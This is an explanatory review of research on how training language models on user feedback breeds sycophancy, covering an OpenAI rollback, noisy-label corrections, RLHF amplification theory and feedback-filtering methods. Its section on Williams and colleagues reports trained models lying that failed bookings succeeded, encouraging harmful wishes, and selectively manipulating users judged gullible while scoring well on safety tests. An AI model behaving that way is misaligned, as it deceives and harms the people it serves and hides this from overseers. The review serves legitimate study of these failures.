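Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

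The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges them by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. If training on clicks makes a model more flattering, that model will also tend to do well in a test that counts clicks.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

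Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, let volunteers try a model early. It did not say it would stop using clicks, which it still described as often useful. Nie and colleagues at Meta were more cautious and wouldn't train their chat characters directly on predicted clicks.

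The episode is good evidence that a reward based on user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same update without the click signal, so the size of the contribution is unknown. Its account also doesn't show that defensive users were responsible, since thumbs-up clicks from people who simply enjoyed being agreed with could have had the same effect.

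### How users notice and handle sycophancy

Users often recognise flattery and try to get around it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, posted between July and December 2025. Some users noticed stock praise at the start of answers. Others compared ChatGPT with other models, or found that it reversed its position when they reworded a question.

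One user building a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported them all. Another complained that it gave in whenever they pushed back, even though the user wasn't always right. Both wanted the assistant to disagree when they were wrong. In a log, a deliberate test could look just like defensive pushback, and a developer who trained the model to give in would make it worse for the person who wrote the message.

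Users who disliked the flattery told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, asked questions that didn't reveal which answer they hoped for, skipped the compliments or moved to another model. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially people coping with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. A single model trained on everyone's clicks would have to average these groups' preferences.

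Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the forum discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10% was positive. These figures deserve little weight because they come from keyword counts that included ordinary words such as "letter" and "press". People who post about sycophancy have also noticed it, so we can learn little from the forum about users who have not.

### What conversation logs leave out

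Users usually don't say when something has gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

Part of this silence arose because 63% of the conversations consisted of a single request and answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%. The models in these conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones fail less often. Potts and Sudhof found that most of the newer models' failures were still invisible, but they tested this on single requests, with no real user to react.

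*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, well below the rate Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in LMSYS. The two teams defined explicit feedback differently, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted every repeated request.

It is also hard to interpret a user's silence. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants (2025)* points out that a person may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they gave up. Similarly, a founder may leave without replying to a warning because they took offence, or because they accepted it and went to revise the plan. Huang found that real users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, so counting only replies may miss some of the people who reacted most strongly.

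Developers can also collect signals from people who don't comment. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid participants as they read answers. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But someone may linger over a sentence because it is unclear, useful or hurtful.

When users reply, their words are weak evidence even of whether they were dissatisfied, let alone why. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 107 people to mark the answers that had dissatisfied them in their own conversations. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those answers from the user's next message, using 824 English messages from the same conversations.

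About 18% of the messages followed an answer that had dissatisfied the user, so random guessing would have an average precision of 18%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that followed such an answer. The best method reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1, given only the message, reached 26%. Some nearly identical messages followed a dissatisfying answer in one case and a satisfactory one in another. One user who had asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick was dissatisfied with the list and wrote "5 more", which reads like an ordinary request.

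None of these public datasets labels self-threat. Kim and colleagues had users choose from seven kinds of dissatisfaction, including misunderstood intent, inaccurate information, refusals, and format or attitude. The list came from research on the faults of language models, so users could only blame the answer. A user hurt by fair criticism and a user who received a rude reply might both have chosen "attitude". Shi and colleagues use nine labels for dissatisfaction. The closest to a cause on the user's side is "unrealistic expectation", which would fit a user who wants the impossible better than one who can't bear to hear that their plan loses money.

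A developer could collect the missing label by asking a small sample of users, just after they object, whether the answer made them doubt their own competence. Experts would separately judge whether the answer was right. The label would be imperfect because some people would deny feeling threatened or not realise that they did, but it would come from the only person with direct access to the feeling.

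Even with that label, a log contains only the answer the user received, so it can't show whether the founder would have accepted the same warning in gentler words. Comparing founders who happened to receive gentle and blunt warnings doesn't settle this, because an assistant may choose gentler words for people who already seem upset. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the wording at random in a small share of conversations, much as they already do with whole models in A/B tests. This would show how many objections gentler wording prevents on average, but not which of the users who objected to a blunt warning would have accepted a gentler one.

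## What happens to a model trained on objections taken at face value

A developer who takes objections at face value labels every answer that draws one as bad, and some of those labels will be wrong. Training can tolerate many wrong labels if they are spread evenly across all kinds of answers, but far fewer if they fall mainly on answers that users don't want to hear.

### Random and one-sided mistakes

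Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and an assistant can either correct it or agree with it. Raters who judge only on quality would prefer the correction in 80 of every 100 comparisons. If careless clicking flips 20% of the labels at random, the correction loses 16 of its 80 wins and gains 4 of the agreeing answer's 20, so it still wins 68.

Defensive users sometimes reject a correction because it is unwelcome, but they have no such reason to reject a response that agrees with their mistake. Their labelling errors therefore favour agreement. If accurate labels would favour the correction in 80 of 100 comparisons, but 45% of those labels flip and none of the others do, the correction is preferred in only 44. A model trained on these labels learns that agreeing with the mistake is better.

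The one-sided flips spoiled more labels than the random ones, 36 against 20, but that doesn't explain the reversal. If 36% of labels flipped at random, the correction would still win 58 comparisons. For a true preference $p$ and a random flip rate $\varepsilon$, the correction wins a share

$$q=p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\,\varepsilon=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Random flips pull this share towards one half, but push it past one half only if more than half of the labels flip. One-sided flips at a rate $f$ reduce a true preference of $p$ to $p(1-f)$, which is below one half once $f$ exceeds $1-1/(2p)$. That threshold is 37.5% when the true preference is 80%, and about 17%, or 10% of all labels, when it is 60%.

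More data helps only if the mistakes are random. As comparisons accumulate, a developer will grow more certain that the correction is the better answer if it wins 68% of the time, but more certain that it is the worse answer if it wins 44% of the time.

Real objections seem to depend on what the answer says. In Huang's WildChat data, mistaken users pushed back more often when the assistant corrected them than when it endorsed their mistake. A developer who treated pushback as a mark against an answer would therefore rank endorsing the mistake above correcting it, though the same rule would give the right ranking when the user is right. The labels would be one-sided in the same way whether users objected out of a sincere mistake or wounded pride. Huang's rates are only a rough guide because they come from different conversations, not from two answers to the same message.

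### Why corrections for noisy labels may not help

Researchers have long known that preference labels contain errors, and several training methods try to correct for them. A well-known one adjusts direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label flips with the same known probability $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the corrected loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

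$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_c,y_r)-\varepsilon\,L(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $L(y_c,y_r)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with $y_c$ as the preferred answer, and $L(y_r,y_c)$ is the loss with the label reversed. The formula breaks down at $\varepsilon=0.5$, because the labels are then pure noise.

On average, this correction is equivalent to replacing the observed share $q$ with $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the example with random flips, it turns 68% back into the true 80%. With one-sided flips, the same $\varepsilon$ turns 44% into 40%, which is further from the truth. If the developer somehow learned that 36% of the labels were wrong and set $\varepsilon$ to match, the result would be 29%. The method is designed for noise that weakens the majority view, so it strengthens whatever most of the labels favour.

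In practice, a developer doesn't know the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* tunes it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same users, they contain the same bias. A low overall error rate can also hide the problem. Suppose unwelcome corrections make up a tenth of all comparisons and 36% of their labels are wrong. Those errors affect only 3.6% of the whole dataset, below the 5–20% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as typical, but the model still learns the wrong lesson about corrections.

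Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that labels flip at a constant rate. They train a second, small model to estimate how likely each label is to have flipped. In one test, they flipped up to 40% of the labels in a public dataset according to features of the answers, then measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. Accuracy fell from 68% to 52% with ordinary DPO, from 70% to 48% with the fixed-rate correction, and only from 73% to 71% with their method.

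That is a large improvement, but the simulated flips depended on the kinds of feature that the method looks for: the answers' length, how predictable their wording is, and how strongly the model prefers one to the other. None of these measures whether an answer contradicts the user. A developer could add that feature, but would still face the harder problem of interpreting the labels. If the correction wins 44% of the time, people may truly prefer it and often flip their labels, or they may truly prefer the other answer. The labels look the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside information about which answer is correct.

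Another approach is to use a model's own predictions to decide which labels should count less. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method first trains a model on all the labels as they stand, then lowers the weight of those that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. If most of the labels on unwelcome corrections favour agreement, the first model will probably favour agreement too, and the method will then lower the weight of the honest labels.

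Luo and colleagues acknowledge that label flips tied to content can mislead the first model even when they are a minority. Their simulations measured how far the learned preferences pointed in the wrong direction. This error was about 0.15 with correct labels. With ordinary DPO, it was 0.38 when flips were random and 0.59 when they were tied to an irrelevant feature. The new weights reduced the 0.59 only to 0.57. They worked much better on a language model with 10–30% of labels flipped at random, where they more than offset the damage. Luo and colleagues didn't test content-linked flips on a language model.

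There is also a proven limit on what anyone can learn from a single label. Suppose a developer knows that 80% of unbiased raters would prefer the correction, and that a particular label had a 50% chance of being flipped. Even the best guess about whether it was flipped will be wrong 20% of the time. Most user objections are single labels, since nobody else rates the same answer in the same conversation.

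*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers deliberate sabotage. It gives worst-case bounds on the damage from a limited number of flipped labels, whichever labels the attacker chooses. Such bounds would also hold for labels flipped by defensive users, but they apply only to a simplified class of models, and a developer would have to know roughly how many labels those users might flip.

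### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

A reward model that slightly prefers agreement needn't produce an assistant that agrees only slightly more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how the size of the effect depends on training. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an assistant to earn high scores from a reward model while penalising it for moving too far from the base model, the version before this training. If training finds the best possible balance, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes

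$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability, $r$ is the reward, and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts against staying close to the base model. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends exponentially on its reward.

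Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's stance and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the probability of agreement by exactly

$$P_{\pi^*_\beta}(A=1)-P_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

The covariance is positive if, among the answers the base model already writes, those that agree with the user have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than the others. If the user is mistaken, a positive covariance means training increases sycophancy. This result holds for any training algorithm that comes close to the best balance.

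With weak optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, which Shapira and colleagues call a positive mean gap. With strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are exceptionally well explained, have a reward of 5. The average correction scores only 0.5, so weak optimisation favours agreement. Above an optimisation strength of about 0.3, the high-reward corrections outweigh the rest, and agreement falls below its original level.

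The mean gap comes from the labels. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the function $\sigma$ to turn a score gap into a win rate. The inverse function turns a win rate $P$ into a gap of $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. If an agreeable wrong answer wins 60% of its comparisons with a correct one, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap is the average of these gaps over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, if the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly.

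Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative mean gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 70% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the mean gap is about −0.16, because the rare large negative gaps outweigh the many small positive ones. A real reward model also makes errors, so a small bias among raters may not carry over to it. If all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, the theorem guarantees that a bias of 0.41 carries over when the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 6.5 percentage points on average.

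If all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another, the gap $\Delta$ between the two rewards multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength. A base model that agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. With $\Delta=\ln 1.5$ and $\beta=1$, the odds become $0.25\times1.5=0.375$, or a probability of 27%. With $\beta=5$, they become $0.25\times1.5^5\approx1.90$, or 65.5%. The table repeats this calculation for the earlier examples.

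| Labels | Correction wins | Reward gap in favour of agreement | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 80% | −1.39 | 5.9% | 0.02% |
| 20% of all labels flip at random | 68% | −0.75 | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 45% of labels favouring the correction flip | 44% | +0.24 | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Agreeable wrong answer wins 60% | 40% | +0.41 | 27.3% | 65.5% |

Random flips make training less effective at removing sycophancy, but stronger optimisation makes up for much of the loss. With one-sided flips, stronger optimisation makes the model worse. A base model that already knows the facts well has some protection. If it agreed with the mistake only 1% of the time, a gap of 0.41 would raise that to 1.5% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 5.

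Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model and perfect optimisation. Real training has none of these, and the figures in the table only illustrate how the mechanism works.

### Reward gaps in existing models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that side with the user above answers that stick to the facts. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers of each kind, which three public reward models then scored. The answers that sided with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

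The other 60–70% is encouraging, since these reward models usually favoured the facts. But the test has weaknesses. One system prompt told the model to support the user and another told it to be accurate, so the answers probably differed in style as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues say that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. At least one prompt, in which the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no factual answer.

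They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-$N$ selection instead of retraining a model. In this method, a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Agreement rose with $N$ on prompts where the average reward had favoured agreement, and fell on the others. Best-of-$N$ can amplify even a tiny gap, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, the best of 4 answers agrees 59% of the time, and the best of 16 agrees 97% of the time. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually smaller.

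This supports the step from reward to behaviour, although selecting for a score that favours agreement would be expected to produce more agreement. The prediction did carry over from one model's answers to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but that is a single pair of models. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the step from labels to reward by training reward models on labels with different amounts of bias.

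The public reward models in these tests learned from ordinary preference datasets, not from users' objections. Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, because someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer an answer that shares it. Defensiveness would also worsen the bias, and comparing users with detached raters wouldn't separate its effect from that of honest error.

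### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement with mistaken users, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than the base model. It is a penalty $\lambda(x)$ on agreement, which applies only when the user's stance is false. An answer that endorses a false stance then earns $r(x,y)-\lambda(x)$, and every other answer keeps its original reward. The penalty's size is

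$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over the others. In the example where the agreeable wrong answer wins 60% of comparisons, the penalty is 0.41 at any strength. It cancels the gap exactly, and the model keeps agreeing 20% of the time. Training can still improve answers in other ways, because the penalty doesn't change the ranking among corrections or among agreeing answers. But it doesn't bring sycophancy below the base model's level, so the model still endorses one mistake in five.

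Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false stance. They didn't test either version, but they point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

The condition that restricts the penalty to false stances is the hardest part to build, because a program that detects agreement can't tell whether the user is right. Without it, the penalty would also apply to agreement with users who are right. Suppose a user is right about a difficult subject, and raters prefer the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. A base model that agrees with this user 80% of the time would reach 92% at strength 5. A penalty of 0.41 on all agreement would cut that to 59%, well below the original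 80%. The damage is much smaller on easy questions. If raters preferred the right answer 80% of the time, agreement would stay above 99% even with the penalty.

Detecting agreement is also difficult because users often imply a stance without stating it, and an answer can endorse a stance through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. For example, it might open with a token disagreement and then support the user's plan.

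### Training on simulated users' ratings

Shapira and colleagues study a bias towards agreement, but users may reward other bad behaviour too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated users' ratings to see what behaviour would emerge. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and built four settings.

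| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful wish, such as smoking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, which fails because of an error that only the assistant can see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure about something risky, such as skipping medication | To play down the risks |
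| Political questions | Asks for an opinion while revealing a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation and repeated the process with new conversations. Every conversation began with a different situation.

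Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In booking assistance, simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed. That admission was a sound answer, but training on the low ratings taught the model to lie. Larger Google Gemma models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

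The habits spread between settings. The model trained on action advice also began to lie about bookings, although it had never trained on them. Its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7, close to the 8.3 of the model trained on bookings.

These simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they were designed to reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues therefore also ran therapy conversations with a mixed group of users, most of whom rewarded good advice. The assistant could read a profile that hinted at each user's type, for example by describing the user as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently. In one example, a restaurant owner had shouted at his staff. The model helped him look for the causes of his anger when his profile described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance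 when it described him as gullible.

In further tests, half of the users were gameable and the model had different clues to each user's type. It learned to target users by their favourite colour when that matched their type. When it had to work out the type from subtle differences or from the conversation, it made more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users. Users who reward honest advice can therefore receive worse answers because of how other people rate.

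These results suggest two risks in the case of the meal-delivery founder. If past messages reveal which founders dislike criticism, a model could learn to flatter those founders and warn everyone else. If the messages don't reveal this, it could learn to soften its warnings to all founders. A developer who looks only at averages would probably miss the selective flattery. When Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on the model trained with 2% gameable users, it scored almost the same as before training.

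The experiments show what training on ratings like these can do, but not how often real users give them. The users were simulated, the booking system failed every time, and in the action-advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience at first. The therapy setting comes closest to defensive pushback, because those users wanted approval and gave the assistant lower ratings when it withheld it. Even there, Williams and colleagues told the simulator how to react and didn't model a threat to anyone's self-view. The 2% result makes the unrealistic users less of a problem, because the effect can occur if only a few real users behave this way and the model can recognise them.

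One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's test results (one sycophancy score fell from 0.14 to 0.06), so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the several versions tested worked reliably, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The filter let much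 of this discouragement through, even though its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. Williams and colleagues found that the model had learned from borderline answers that the filter classified as harmless. The thumbs-down labels may also have contributed. The filter screened for harmful answers, so it would have left in sound answers that users had rated badly, and training would still have pushed the model away from them. Williams and colleagues didn't test a filter that removes undeserved thumbs-downs.

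## Training experiments that sort feedback by what the user says

Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful answers before training but left users' undeserved complaints in the data. Other researchers have built filters for the feedback. Most of these filters compare a user's message with the original request to determine what a model may learn from the message.

### Splitting a message into parts

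Li and colleagues call their method SLIFT. It uses the labels Fix, Spec and Null: a Fix is a property that every valid answer must have, a Spec is one that a valid answer may have, and everything else is Null. The model in training does the sorting itself. It then learns through two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The process has four steps:

1. The model reads the request, the answer and the user's next message, and lists each correction, criticism, preference or new request as a separate part. Its prompt forbids adding requirements that the user didn't state.
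2. The model labels each part, this time seeing only that part and the request. The prompt warns that a later demand doesn't prove the original request included it. If the model can't apply the criteria reliably, it must choose Null.
3. The Fix parts train one adapter, the Generalist, which changes how the model answers by default. Training follows the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the hint contains only the Fix parts, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.
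4. The Spec parts train the other adapter, the Specialist. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or writes brief instructions for one revision.

Null parts don't teach either adapter to change anything. If a message contains only null parts, the conversation becomes an example of an answer the Specialist should leave alone. Training on a thumbs-down, by contrast, pushes the model away from the answer whether or not the user had a reason.

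### What the sorting added

Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B, on 15,000 real conversations from the dataset that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat. The table compares SLIFT with the original hint method, which uses the whole message, and with no training. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the new answer above the one in the log.

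| Model | Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro | Beats logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.6% | 44.5% | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Whole message | 79.8% | 41.8% | 60.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | SLIFT | 86.4% | 47.7% | 62.2% | 78.8% |
| Ministral3-14B | None | 65.9% | 63.8% | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| Ministral3-14B | Whole message | 63.5% | 60.8% | 50.5% | 78.2% |
| Ministral3-14B | SLIFT | 69.7% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 81.1% |

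Training on whole messages made both models worse on all four tests. So did two other methods, which trained on answers rewritten to suit the user's message. SLIFT improved three of the four scores and left MMLU-Pro almost unchanged.

SLIFT also differs from these methods in ways unrelated to sorting, such as the penalty for drifting and the chance to revise an answer. Li and colleagues therefore removed one piece of SLIFT at a time. The table gives the results for Ministral3-14B, including its score on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated users' feedback.

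| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| One label for the whole message | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Labelling without the request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| One adapter for both Fix and Spec | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| No training on Spec parts | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| No examples of leaving an answer alone | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| No training at all | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |

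Labelling without the request removed nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval and almost three quarters of the gain on MemoryBench. So a message alone is a poor guide to what a model should learn, even when the labels are the same. The version without examples of leaving an answer alone dropped sharply on IFEval, probably because its Specialist revised answers that already followed the instructions.

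None of these versions trained on Null parts, so we can't tell how much SLIFT gained by ignoring them. That is the most relevant question for defensive pushback. Null parts were also a large share of the feedback, about 38% of the parts from real users and 26% of those from simulated users.

Li and colleagues also had a separate language model check the labels. On real users' feedback, it agreed with 83–85% of them. Of 500 parts labelled Fix, it relabelled 22 as Null, and such errors could teach the model something false. The checker had only the request and the part to work from, as the original labeller did, so it may have repeated some of the same mistakes.

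None of the tests measured sycophancy. The scores in the last column of the first table come from a reward model that learned from users' satisfaction, so a more flattering model could have scored higher there.

### The founder's objection under SLIFT

Suppose the meal-delivery founder asks for a review of a plan that states both figures, 40 dollars for advertising and 25 dollars of income per customer. The assistant warns about the 15-dollar loss, and the founder objects. SLIFT's definitions give these labels for some of the things the founder might write:

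| Part of the message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You're wrong." | Null | It requests no change. |
| "You know nothing about business." | Null | It requests no change. |
| "You read 52 dollars as 25." | Null | The plan says 25. If it said 52, this would be a Fix. |
| "Mention what I've done well, too." | Spec | A valid review could leave this out. |
| "Now write me a slogan." | Null | This is a separate task. |
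| "You should have said the plan is sound." | Null | No valid review could say this about a plan that loses money on every customer. |

The first two are easy because the prompt lists "pure reaction without a requested change" as a reason to choose Null. The last is harder because it mentions a specific property of the answer, and the request to "review my plan" allows for a favourable review. To choose the right label, the model must work out that the plan loses money.

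If the model doesn't do that calculation, it might choose Spec (since a review can be favourable) or even Fix. A Fix label would train the Generalist to endorse plans like this one by default. A Spec label would do less damage, because SLIFT uses a refinement only if something in the request or the Generalist's answer makes it relevant. The founder's wish for approval doesn't count as a reason to use it, although a model could still find one in an optimistic plan.

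The model labels feedback without seeing the assistant's answer. This stops the assistant's opinion from influencing the label, but it also hides the calculation that would expose the founder's mistake, so the model has to find the loss again from the plan. With a complaint such as "you should have said my cover letter sounds confident", there is no calculation to repeat, so the label depends on the model's subjective judgment.

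If the plan does say 52 dollars, the message "Are you blind? You read 52 as 25" contains an insult and a valid correction. SLIFT can discard the insult and learn from the correction, whereas a filter that rejects hostile messages would discard both.

### Rewriting answers to suit the complaint

SLIFT can learn without a corrected answer, whereas Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, create one from the user's complaint. They had GPT-4o sort users' messages in WildChat. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% tried again with feedback, 5% tried again without feedback, and 1% were positive.

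For each message in which a user tried again with feedback, Llama-3.1-8B revised its previous answer to suit that user. Jin and colleagues paired each revision with the original answer, marked the revision as preferred, and trained the same model on these pairs. They also gave the model a short summary of how each user liked to be answered, drawn from that user's past conversations.

They discarded any pair in which a reward model scored the revision below the original. They also removed pairs if the original was short or scored very low, or if the two scores were more than one point apart, because the request in such pairs is often unclear.

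Without filtering, training raised the model's score by 2.5 points on a test based on WildChat users and by 3.3 points on standard tests. With filtering, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. The scores they list elsewhere imply filtered gains of about 22 points on both, but under either set of figures, most of the improvement clearly came from filtering.

The content of users' complaints seems to have mattered much less. In another version, the model wrote new answers without seeing the complaint or its earlier answer. This version scored 46.3% on the WildChat test, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on revisions and 32.5% for the untrained one. On AlpacaEval, the two trained versions were only half a point apart. Users' messages helped most with matching individual tastes.

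Their filter would not reliably catch defensive pushback. GPT-4o would probably classify "You're wrong, the plan is sound" as trying again with feedback. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to follow safety and ethical guidelines whatever the user says, but no instruction to check whether the user is right. The model could therefore praise the plan, and only the reward model could then keep that praise out of the training data.

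Shapira and colleagues tested reward models and found that, on 30–40% of prompts, the models gave a higher average score to answers that sided with the user. The reward model used by Jin and colleagues also receives the summary of the user's preferences as input. If that summary says the founder likes encouragement, the model may score the praise higher and keep a pair that should have been discarded.

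The filter could also discard genuine corrections. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted four kinds of error in answers to each of 500 difficult requests. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors when given feedback and 86.3% without it. In 205 cases, only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. When asked which revision was better, a stronger Gemini model chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. Automated judges may therefore miss the corrections that developers most need users to provide.

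Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback from real conversations. They first had a model filter the feedback, keeping only what should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the filter should drop that preference. The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the 165 decisions checked.

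With this feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints, compared with 70% without it. A complaint counted as resolved if the new answer did what the user had asked, so these figures don't show that the complaints were right. For example, if the founder's complaint passed the filter, a review praising the plan would count as a success.

Jin and colleagues have evidence that valid complaints help even when they offer no solution. They took 10,000 flawed solutions to maths problems and had a simulated user point to the first wrong step, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Every complaint was true, though. A harder test would include false complaints about correct solutions and measure whether the model learned to make those solutions worse.

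### When users are polite about failure

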